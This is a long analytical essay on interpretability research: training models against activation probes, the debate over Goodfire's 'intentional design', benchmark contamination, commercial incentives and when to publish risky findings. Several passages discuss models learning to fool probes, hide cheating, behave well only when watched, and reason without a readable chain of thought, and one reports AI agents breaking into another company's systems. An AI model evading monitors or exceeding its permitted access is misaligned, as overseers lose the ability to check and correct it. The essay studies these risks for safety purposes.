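The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the reply. They don't read the activations of the model in training, so that model gains nothing by rearranging them. It could still learn to write replies that mislead the frozen copy, and the researchers added the legibility and relevance scores partly to keep the text natural.

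After 360 training steps, the full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Ten percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model's own answers, without the probes. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. The last 13 came from errors that the corrections fixed. For each flagged claim, the full system generated 32 replies and used the probes to help choose the best.

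The trained model produced 31% fewer hallucinations without inserted corrections. The untrained Gemma did about as well when the system monitored it and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from running probes alongside the model, which does not require training the model on them.

General capability hardly changed. The largest difference across ten standard benchmarks was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Under the two-score method, this looks like a gain in reliability with almost no capability externality.

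A competitor might be more interested in the method's low cost. Computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000. Developers can check answers cheaply in mathematics and programming but not in most other work, where probes could provide a training signal. Prasad and colleagues want to try the method on sycophancy and needlessly long code.

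#### Whether the probes kept working

The researchers ran the scoring probes on the trained model's own activations and used the scores to choose among replies. The chosen replies were about as good as those chosen with the frozen copy. This suggests that training had not spoiled the probes, but the comparison used a single training run.

The monitoring probes were not part of the reward. On the trained model, 88% of their alarms were correct and they caught 61% of hallucinations. With inserted corrections, these figures were 85% and 56%. The probes were clearly still useful, but finding out whether training had weakened them would require the same measurement on the untrained model under the same conditions.

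Another problem is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results. If Gemini accepts some kind of false claim, the probes learn to accept it too, and the final grading misses it. The researchers audited labels by hand to reduce this risk.

They conclude that in this case learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, and they accept that further training might change this. Hallucination is also a fairly easy test, because a model can earn its reward by withdrawing a claim it is unsure of, and so has little to gain from concealment. A model that earns rewards by cheating at its tasks would have a much stronger incentive to keep cheating and hide it.

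### The dispute over intentional design

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), co-founder Thomas McGrath describes the larger aim of such experiments as splitting each training update into understandable parts and choosing which of them the model learns.

In McGrath's example, a model trains on text in which someone solves mathematics problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training teaches it to do both. A sparse autoencoder can show which features the update would strengthen, and a developer could then keep the mathematics and drop the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate features from the update does not work, because the model learns to talk like a pirate another way. McGrath says that other algorithms avoid this by not working against the training process, though Goodfire can so far shape only relatively simple behaviour.

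#### The critics

The next day Satya Benson asked on the forum LessWrong whether the company was managing the risks properly. A commenter replying under *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argued that choosing among the parts of an update would be safe only if developers could interpret all of them correctly. Since they cannot, the training pressure shifts to the parts that nobody understands. Even Steerling, a model designed for transparency, has such a part, the remainder r.

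Another critic, in the LessWrong thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, objected to McGrath's complaint that developers now work by guess and check, training a model and then evaluating it. The critic thought this clumsy cycle was one of the best assurances that nobody had optimised a model's internals to look good.

#### Nanda's defence of the research

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replied that safety researchers, himself included, had worked for some time on methods that use model internals in training. He does not know whether developers of the most advanced models should use these methods, but he thinks somebody has to find out, since it may be easier to specify good behaviour from a model's internals than from its outputs. For example, a developer might want to reward a model for acting well for the right reasons, not merely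 because it knew someone was watching.

Nanda also argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what developers want. People accept this for behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid it for internals. The damage depends on the details:

- Reinforcement learning may be less harmful than passing gradients through a probe, because gradients tell the model exactly how to change its activations to defeat it.
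- A frozen probe worries him less than one that developers retrain every hundred steps. After training against a frozen probe, they can probably fit a new one. Constant retraining pushes the model towards activations that no probe can read.
- Training takes the path of least resistance. If the model can easily behave well, the probe only has to be harder to evade than good behaviour is to learn.
- He guesses that using internals purely for capability, for example to get tidier code, would do less harm to auditing than using them to make a model safe.

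The last of these complicates the usual worry about capability externalities. Training against a deception probe is a safety measure, but it may destroy a tool that safety researchers need, whereas training for tidy code makes the model more useful and may leave the probe intact. Nanda offers this as speculation, but it follows naturally from the held-out measure argument, since a tool loses its value for measuring whichever property developers train on.

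A commenter replied that the critics were mainly concerned about losing a held-out detector. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's internals for a problem they have hidden, but training on the internals leaves them nothing else to check. Nanda answered that internals include many things, and that one kind of tool may still work when another fails. He also doubted that interpretability was yet much use as a final check, since he knew of no lie detector he would trust.

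They also disagreed about how quickly companies would adopt such methods. Nanda thought the engineering would be too much trouble for frontier developers unless the gains were large. One commenter estimated that it would take a few days, and Nanda conceded that using a probe only as a reward would be less difficult than he had suggested. Another worry in the discussion was that companies would assume a method was harmless until somebody proved otherwise. *Features as Rewards* gives the critics some support, because a small team made the method work cheaply, though only on a 12-billion-parameter model.

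#### Goodfire's replies

McGrath agrees that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. He proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A final test happens once, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

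This works only if the two sets fail in different ways. In the invented example, the second tool caught 60% of both visible and hidden deception. If it instead catches 70% of visible deception and 20% of hidden deception, it still raises 60 alarms before training. If all 75 answers then become hidden, it raises about 23, and the developer concludes that deception has fallen by more than half when it hasn't fallen. McGrath accepts that tools may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which would limit how independent any such test could be.

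In the LessWrong thread, McGrath wrote that he would endorse using these techniques in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to this problem. He also thought leading AI companies were unlikely to be customers, because they would want exclusive rights and could rebuild the technology themselves. But he did not rule them out, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or methods with a small and bounded effect on capability. *Our Series B*, Goodfire's announcement of its latest funding, describes one platform that offers customers both training pipelines and monitors.

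McGrath and his critics therefore agree that nobody should yet rely on this in the most powerful models. They disagree about whether developing and publishing the methods makes careless use more likely.

#### Other proposals for keeping a check

Byrnes thinks one kind of AI system might avoid the obvious failure of training with a probe, in which the system's beliefs become harder for the probe to read. In his rough model of the brain, beliefs and desires are separate and are learned in different ways. For example, someone who believes a distant friend is suffering may feel sad, which changes what they want without directly changing the belief. If an AI system had the same separation, a probe could read its beliefs while the reward changed only its desires, so training would not directly cause this failure. He later added that the system could still stumble on a plan that evades the probe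 and learn to repeat it. Today's language models have no such clear division between beliefs and desires.

Another LessWrong post, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, suggests that companies run their evaluations on the version of a model from before it trained on interpretability tools, and trust the new version no more than the old one. This preserves the tools' value for the old version but gives little direct evidence about the new one, which is the one the company wants people to use. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, from March 2026, accepts that such training could easily go wrong, but still considers it the most promising path because current methods only specify what good outputs look like.

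### Public benchmarks and private test sets

Benchmarks can also lose their value because a model may have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its solution passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said in an audit that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In September the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

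These two defects can make each other worse. A model that solves a problem differently from the published solution may fail a faulty test, while a model that has memorized that solution passes. Among high scores, a higher score could then reflect more memorization as much as better programming.

A private test set partly protects against this. If the questions never appear in public, they are unlikely to enter the training data by accident, and a company cannot train on them deliberately. But developers can still train on similar problems, and a tester who queries a company's model over the internet sends the questions to that company's servers.

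Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a benchmark for wrong answers, ambiguous questions or tests that reject correct solutions, so they have to trust whoever keeps it. That matters most if the keeper takes money from the companies it evaluates. If SWE-bench Verified had been private, only a few people would have had the chance to find its faults.

An organization that keeps its test questions private can still allow some outside scrutiny by publishing a sample, letting independent auditors see the rest, and releasing old questions when new ones replace them. It can also compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 55% on private ones of equal difficulty, its developers have probably trained it on the public set or something close to it.

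Researchers could keep a probe private in the same way, by withholding its weights and training examples, but secrecy protects a probe less well than it protects a benchmark. A model that memorised an old set of programming problems can still be tested fairly on a new set. But if training against a public deception probe has changed how the model represents deception, a private probe that looks for the same pattern may also fail.

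### Do tools transfer more easily than designs?

Evaluation tools hardly raise the problem of separability, since researchers make most of them for opaque models. Goodfire described a deployment with the Japanese company Rakuten in October 2025 that used probes built on sparse autoencoders to detect personal information. In February 2026, Goodfire published an account of collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

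Benchmarks are the easiest tools to apply to other models, because they need no access to a model's internals. A trained probe fits the activations of one model, so a developer usually has to train a new probe for a different model. That takes labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which a company can get from its own models. Circuit tracers are harder to adapt, especially to architectures with recurrent layers. For probes and circuit tracers, the published method is therefore more valuable than the specific tool built with it.

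Tools therefore transfer to opaque models more easily than designs do, and the second premise of the argument against publishing is nearly always true of tools. But the transfer itself is much less worrying, because a good probe makes an opaque model slightly less opaque, whereas an opaque copy of an interpretable design has lost its transparency. The harm comes later, if a developer uses the probe to improve the model, which makes the system stronger but the probe less reliable for checking it.

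Someone who publishes a probe cannot easily restrict it to harmless uses. A program that scores a finished model can also score a model in training, and a developer can use that score as a reward with little extra code.

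## Incentives for transparency compared with incentives for capability

The third premise of the argument against publishing is that developers have reason to use published work to make their models more capable without making them more transparent. Whether they have such a reason depends on the decision they face. A company that cares only about profit may still want tools for examining its own models, because faults are expensive. It has less reason to publish those tools, and even less to sell an interpretable model that performs worse than a rival's opaque one.

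### Why companies pay for interpretability

Interpretability research has a commercial benefit, according to Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, because engineers find it hard to improve a model they do not understand. They cite the Hyena paper as an example. They think the benefit could be significant, but call it indirect because nobody knows in advance which improvements will follow. They expect most customers to pay little attention to such research. The technical specialists whom companies compete to hire do notice it, so it also helps with recruitment.

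In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a test of the company's tools for finding faults in models. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hopes that such tools will eventually work like a medical scan that finds most of a model's problems before release.

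Serious failures make companies want these tools more. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand this and other breaches. They did not agree on a sale. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed The Information's reporting, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. In November, OpenAI instead agreed to let Goodfire's researchers monitor its training runs from inside the company.

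Investors also expect demand. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors in an earlier round, and IT之家 reported that Anthropic contributed $1 million.

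A valuation reflects what investors hope a company will earn, which may differ greatly from what customers pay today. OpenAI's reported interest is better evidence of demand because OpenAI would have used the tools itself. However, the report relies on unnamed sources, and a buyer might also have wanted Goodfire's staff or wanted to keep its technology from competitors. None of these sums shows how a developer divides its budget between interpretability and capability. That would require figures for its spending on staff and computing power in each area.

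The incentives also depend on what customers are buying. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of the February round, describes one line of business in which the product is an explanation. The company analysed a biological model built by Prima Mente and says it found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. A customer like this wants to know what an existing model has learned, so nobody has to accept a weaker model. Goodfire also invites a few partners to order custom interpretable models, which suggests that it sees some demand for interpretable designs.

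### What companies published

Delaney and colleagues also counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and searched a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in their titles. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at one of the companies. They assigned each of the 80 papers to the best-fitting category, and separately judged how much companies would want research in each category for commercial reasons.

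| Type of research | Papers | Expected effect on the usefulness of products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Large and often quick |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect but possibly significant |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May teach developers how to make models more capable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely for current and near-future systems |

The remaining 19 papers covered subjects such as robustness and honesty. The largest category also had the clearest commercial value, since training on human feedback makes a model much more helpful to its users. "Safety by design" here means alternatives to ordinary neural networks, such as systems with mathematical proofs that their risk is below some threshold. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain uninterested in these alternatives and thought progress might depend on funding from governments, charities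 or universities.

The 19 interpretability papers may reflect one company's priorities more than a general commercial incentive. The study attributes 12 of 17 papers to Anthropic. The total of 17 is probably left over from an earlier version, which missed some papers because of a coding error, but 12 would also be a majority of 19. These counts are more than two years old, exclude companies' unpublished research, and give large and small projects the same weight.

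### Why a company might not share its tools

Delaney and colleagues regarded interpretability research as less problematic to publish than some robustness research that could help attackers. They also pointed out that companies may have reason to hide safety research from competitors if it makes models more capable. That applies to many interpretability tools, because a tool that finds the cause of a fault in one company's model may help a rival fix the same fault.

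Amodei's essay shows how the two motives can conflict. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", particularly in industries that value explanations, and that competitors who did not want this should invest more in interpretability themselves. Using rivalry to encourage safety research is clever, but the advantage lasts only while other companies lack equally good tools. A company that builds tools for this reason therefore also has a reason to keep the best ones private.

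Similarly, Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire says it will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work but was pleased that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

Companies can also discourage their staff from sharing information with outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two said the company had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations or how much they told them. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* (2026) argues that the remaining staff have good reason to be sceptical of OpenAI's assurances.

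### Astra and the cost of readable reasoning

The dismissed researchers had been objecting to a loss of transparency in OpenAI's own models. Models such as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can check these steps for signs that a model is about to do something harmful, although they may not fully reflect how the model reached its answer. Reading the chain of thought serves much the same purpose as interpretability research but is not part of that field.

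Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. A conventional model passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. With recurrent depth, the model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and runs those layers again before writing the token. (This differs from the recurrence in Mamba, which carries information from one token to the next.) According to Understanding AI, a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory, which makes it cheaper to run. It can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

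OpenAI's own documentation for Astra reports a substantial fall in how well people can monitor its chain of thought. In one independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable completed 20% of such tasks, Astra would complete about 68%.

Recurrent depth is probably not the only cause of lost transparency. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. Models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control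 over the chain of thought. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. A company that avoided recurrent depth would therefore still lose some transparency.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has defended Astra's design. He said that the number of steps in its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). He had also helped write a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI gave up some of this kind of transparency despite his support for it.

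OpenAI could instead have used a smaller model with a long chain of thought. Its earlier research found that such a model can sometimes match a stronger model with a short chain, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the newer study. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, a considerable expense for a company that answers millions of requests. Mint's opinion column *Caution* argues that OpenAI chose the commercial advantage and so started a more dangerous race. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already discussing similar techniques, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* (2026), which is based on The Information's coverage.

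Astra supports the third premise because OpenAI, a leading developer, accepted less transparency in return for better performance and lower costs. OpenAI's own interpretable design, the weight-sparse transformer, was far too expensive to be an alternative. Astra is not a case of transfer, since nobody has shown that OpenAI took recurrent depth from an interpretable design.

Interpretability tools can become more valuable when a product becomes less transparent. Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. If a model's chain of thought becomes less informative, the company needs other evidence, which it could look for in the model's activations. A developer can therefore choose a less readable design and also spend more on interpretability.

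### A choice between two developers

A simple example shows why a developer might choose an opaque design even if it would prefer everyone to be transparent. Suppose developers A and B sell competing models. Each can use an opaque design or an interpretable one that performs 20% worse. The 20% figure is invented.

If two competing developers both sell opaque models, each has sales of 50. If both sell interpretable models, customers get less from them and each developer has sales of 40. If only one model is opaque, most customers prefer it, so the opaque model brings in 65 and the interpretable one 25. Opaque models also fail in unforeseen ways, and a bad accident damages trust in the whole industry, so each opaque model costs each developer 12.

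| A's design | B's design | A's sales | B's sales | Accident losses for each developer | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | Interpretable | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Opaque | Interpretable | 65 | 25 | 12 | 53 | 13 |
| Interpretable | Opaque | 25 | 65 | 12 | 13 | 53 |
| Opaque | Opaque | 50 | 50 | 24 | 26 | 26 |

Without a rule, A does better with an opaque design whatever B does. If B's model is interpretable, A earns 53 instead of 40. If B's is opaque, A earns 26 instead of 13. B has the same incentives, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both choose opaque designs and earn 26 each, although each would earn 40 if both designs were interpretable.

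If a rule binds both developers, each earns 40. A developer who wants to be transparent but fears losing customers could sensibly ask for one.

If a rule binds only A, B still chooses the opaque design and earns 53. A earns 13, half of what it earned without the rule. Only one of the two models is now opaque, but it has 72% of the sales. A has a strong reason to oppose the rule or move somewhere it does not apply. A developer would have the same problem if it made a voluntary promise that its rival did not match.

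A large lead would make transparency easier to choose. If A's opaque model performed at 125 and B's at 100, A could give up 20% of its performance for transparency and still match B. Amodei similarly argues that export controls on AI chips could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they build the most powerful systems. But no one with a lead has to use it this way, and a company might prefer to stay 25% ahead.

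#### Why a cheap tool is different

Now suppose someone publishes a tool that works on any model. It costs 1 to use and prevents a quarter of the accidents, so accidents from an opaque model that its developer has checked with the tool cost each developer 9 instead of 12.

A saves 3 by using the tool on its own model and pays 1, so it gains 2 whatever B does. B has the same incentive. Both will use the tool without a rule, and each then earns

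50 − (2 × 9) − 1 = 31

which is better than 26. If a rule required only A to use it, A would still earn 50 − 9 − 12 − 1 = 28, so the rule would not put it at a disadvantage. This is why companies may adopt interpretability tools readily while refusing interpretable designs. The tool does less good, however, since both developers would earn 40 if they gave up opaque models altogether.

If A built the tool itself in this example, B's use of it would cut A's accident losses by another 3, so A would gain by giving it away. But if the tool also makes B's product more reliable, and B takes sales worth 5 from A as a result, A will keep it secret.

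A company might also adopt an interpretability tool and then ignore what it finds. Suppose a bad result would delay a release, losing the company 10 units of sales but preventing accidents that would have cost it only 3. The company would then have reason to release the model anyway, although the accidents would also harm other people. Fixing a fault that annoys customers is easier to justify, so commercial incentives favour using the tools for debugging over using them as a final check before release. Training directly on a tool's output may also make the tool less reliable for that check.

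### Could understandable models win commercially?

The example assumed that nobody pays extra for transparency. Let c be the sales that a developer loses by offering a weaker model, d its own accident losses that it avoids, and p the extra sales it makes to customers who need an understandable model. It will choose the interpretable design if

p + d > c

In the example, c is 25 and d is 12, so p has to be more than 13.

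Amodei's essay gives a reason to expect such customers. He writes that the law prevents companies from using opaque models for some purposes, such as mortgage assessment, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He also thinks opacity keeps AI out of other financial and safety-critical work, because nobody can put firm limits on how a model will behave and a few mistakes could do great harm. A company that could explain its models' decisions might have these markets to itself for a while.

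This would not necessarily make opaque models disappear. Suppose that customers who need explanations are worth 20 to a single interpretable developer, but only 10 to each if there are two. If B is opaque, A now earns more with the interpretable design (33 instead of 26). But if A is interpretable, B still earns more with the opaque design (53 instead of 50). A then serves banks and hospitals, while B sells a stronger opaque model to everybody else. Safety researchers would welcome A's success, but they worry mainly about B's model.

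Reducing the performance lost to interpretability would do more to change what both companies choose. If lost sales rise in proportion to lost performance, each percentage point of lost performance reduces sales by 1.25 in the example. A developer would keep transparency without any premium as long as it reduced performance by less than about 10%. The small, fixed penalty that Guide Labs measured for Steerling's concept module might be below that, though nobody has shown this for a model near the frontier.

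Goodfire goes further and calls the black-box approach an unnecessary handicap. If understanding a model makes it better, there is no dilemma, because even a selfish developer would choose transparency. Some of Goodfire's results support the idea that understanding a model helps fix particular faults, such as hallucinations. They do not show that an interpretable model can beat the best opaque one overall, and Goodfire has an obvious interest in claiming that transparency helps.

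Another Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, argued in October 2026 that ordinary networks are much easier to read than people think. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that nearly 90% of neuron "poles", roughly the directions in which a neuron can respond, have one main job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026). If Cammarata is right, developers could learn more from the opaque models they already have, and would have even less reason to choose an interpretable design.

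Buyers can also compare performance much more easily than transparency. They can look up benchmark scores and prices, or try two models on the same work. They have no equally simple way to check a company's claim that it understands its model. Until they do, a developer may get little commercial reward for real transparency and some for merely claiming it.

### Testing, disclosure and understanding in law

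Legal rules can help companies escape the dilemma only if they require what competition discourages, and many do not. Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models, although when they wrote, standards bodies had not yet settled the details. This kind of requirement creates demand for evaluation tools, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to understand a model's internals, because developers can evaluate a model by testing its behaviour.

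Delaney and colleagues thought that requirements to explain individual decisions would probably demand large advances in interpretability. Such rules could encourage companies to invest early, since a company with better tools than its rivals would comply more easily. But they could also discourage investment, because a regulator cannot demand an explanation that nobody can give, and a company that makes explanations possible might bring burdensome rules on itself. For instance, a government might want proof that driverless cars ignore pedestrians' demographic details when planning for a crash, and a carmaker could provide that proof only if it understood the model's internals well.

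Amodei opposed requiring companies to inspect their models' internals, at least for the time being, because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which behaved more responsibly. Disclosure would strengthen the incentive for transparency if customers or job applicants rewarded the better companies, but it would do little to persuade a developer whose customers care mainly about performance.

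The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, seems to have prompted some outside scrutiny. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported that on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including Goodfire, and linked them to its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Such an assessment can succeed without anyone understanding how the model works. Goodfire will examine model internals because OpenAI chose to include that in its programme.

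The assessments also show how much control a company can keep over what outsiders learn. Altman had promised employee-like access, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research, another of the assessors, to protect its intellectual property, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Transluce, which will review OpenAI's alignment tests, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

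## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

OpenAI's terms with its assessors limit what outsiders may publish about its models. Researchers also have to decide what to publish about their own interpretability results. That decision depends on whether the last two premises of the argument against publishing hold, namely that developers would not soon have found the result themselves and that the harm from stronger opaque models outweighs what safety researchers gain from the paper.

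### A simple calculation

A rough estimate can combine the two premises:

value of publishing = S − p × T × (1 − r)

Here p is the chance that developers use the result to build stronger models, T is how many months sooner those models would arrive because of it, and r is the chance that developers would soon have found the result anyway. S is the safety gain, measured as the number of months of faster capability progress it would make up for.

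The numbers below are invented.

| | Toy-model study | Major architectural insight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain (S) | 0.2 months | 1 month |
| Chance of capability use (p) | 1% | 50% |
| Time brought forward (T) | 1 month | 8 months |
| Chance of independent discovery (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm | 0.005 months | 2 months |
| Value of publishing | +0.195 | −1 |

On these numbers, researchers should publish the toy-model study and hold back the architectural insight. But a moderate change to any one input reverses the answer for the architectural insight:

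| Change | Value of publishing the insight |
|---|---|
| Independent discovery rises from 50% to 80% | +0.2 |
| Chance of capability use falls from 50% to 20% | +0.2 |
| Time brought forward falls from 8 months to 3 | +0.25 |
| Safety gain rises from 1 month to 3 | +1 |

The answer for the toy-model study is much more stable. Its value stays at 0.14 or above if p rises to 10%, if T rises to 12 months, or if r falls to zero. Among these changes, it turns negative only if p and T both rise, so an author would have to be badly wrong about both. This fits the advice in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that beginners working without a mentor shouldn't worry much, because a first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

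People will probably disagree most about S, because it depends partly on how dangerous they think stronger opaque models are. Someone who sees little danger in them would accept many months of faster progress for a small safety gain, and would publish both papers.

### Would somebody else have found it?

A single probability of independent discovery is a simplification, because it leaves out how long the discovery would have taken, which is what matters. *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk*, a forum post about keeping other people's dangerous ideas secret, argues that if someone tells you an idea you would have had yourself a week later, they can fairly ask you to keep it secret for only a week.

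The wait before another laboratory makes the same discovery depends heavily on how many are working on the problem. If one other laboratory has a 5% chance of making the discovery each month, the average wait is 20 months. If five laboratories each have that chance independently, the probability that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the average wait is 4.4 months. Researchers can look for signs that others are working on the problem, such as recent papers that come close to the same result. In the case of H3, another team had already combined state-space layers with attention.

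What the other discoverer would do with the result also matters. The formula discounts only the harm, which makes sense if a company would find the idea and use it in private. The harm would then happen anyway, but safety researchers would learn nothing unless someone else published. If the other discoverer would publish, safety researchers would get their benefit from that paper instead, so the discount applies to both sides:

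value of publishing = (1 − r) × (S − p × T)

For the architectural insight, S − p × T is 1 − 4 = −3. A higher r makes the loss smaller but cannot turn it into a gain. Independent discovery is therefore a much better reason to publish when rivals are likely to keep the idea secret. Even then it does not fully justify publishing, because a paper helps every company instead of only the one that made the discovery.

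### Why a few papers may carry most of the effect

Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to have most of the effect, and the original transformer paper is an example. If they are right, the average paper's effect is a poor predictor of the next paper's.

Suppose researchers in a field write 100 papers. Ninety-nine of them each have a safety gain of 0.1 months and an expected harm of 0.01 months, while the other has a safety gain of 5 months and an expected harm of 10 months. That one paper accounts for 91% of the total expected harm, yet a random sample of 20 papers has an 80% chance of not including it. Somebody who has seen 20 harmless papers has therefore learned very little about whether the field produces dangerous ones.

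The same numbers can be used to compare publication policies:

| Policy | Total value in months |
|---|---|
| Withhold everything | 0 |
| Publish everything | +3.9 |
| Withhold the five papers that look riskiest, with a 60% chance of including the dangerous one | +6.5 |
| Withhold only the dangerous paper | +8.9 |

Even unreliable screening does better here than a blanket rule, because withholding four or five ordinary papers loses so little. But safety benefits also vary between papers. If the exceptional paper had a safety gain of 11 months instead of 5, publishing everything would be the best of these policies, and careful screening would withhold the field's most valuable result.

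### Positions on secrecy

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers first show a few trusted people and organisations any work with high potential to advance AI capabilities, and publish the rest widely. They advised caution in doubtful cases because nobody can take back a published insight.

#### Soares and the closed network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, supports interpretability research but encourages researchers to keep it closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. He would welcome a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

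His advice depends on timing. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to such insights, and he thought keeping research private would slow the field's growth, which he considered important. But he expected any field successful enough to make a real difference to find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, so he thought it would have to start working in private before it found them. He also thought it much more important to keep research that directly improves capabilities private.

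One commenter objected that only worried researchers would hold back, so the fastest-moving systems would come from teams that like sharing and assume capable AI will be safe automatically. This objection applies less to a network whose members keep working and share their results with each other. The practical difficulties seem more serious. Lucius Bushnaq noted that organisations had almost no secure way to discuss sensitive results. He suggested starting with honour-based confidentiality agreements, because building a system later could take time when it was most valuable. Another commenter on Soares's post imagined lists of trusted people, standard security levels and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that these measures would make research less efficient.

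A network also needs members who can keep their promise. Someone who works for a company that competes on capability will find it hard to learn a valuable technique and never let it influence their work. Stephen Casper suggested that people doing risky research should have no financial stake in any windfall from it.

#### The case for openness

In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) describes entering the alignment field convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, and later coming to oppose secrecy fairly strongly except in exceptional circumstances. One reason is that scientific progress usually depends on many people. A small group of insiders is unlikely to have most of the ideas needed, and may be overwhelmed by requests to assess other people's secrets. Beren notes that Einstein was a patent clerk, and could have discovered nothing if physics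 had circulated only among professors at a few elite universities. This is a good argument against closing a whole field, but a weaker one against withholding an occasional result. Some fields, such as information theory, also owed a great deal to a few people's ideas.

A commenter on Soares's post argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine that one brilliant insight will solve interpretability. Much of the field consists of tools, which improve through use. Cars and software libraries became good after thousands of small changes, many prompted by user complaints. The commenter would rather have had capabilities arrive six months earlier if everyone could easily look inside their models. In the formula, that means giving widely used tools an S of more than six months. The argument fits circuit tracers and similar software well. The commenter accepted that a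 field based on one large insight could keep its work secret with less harm.

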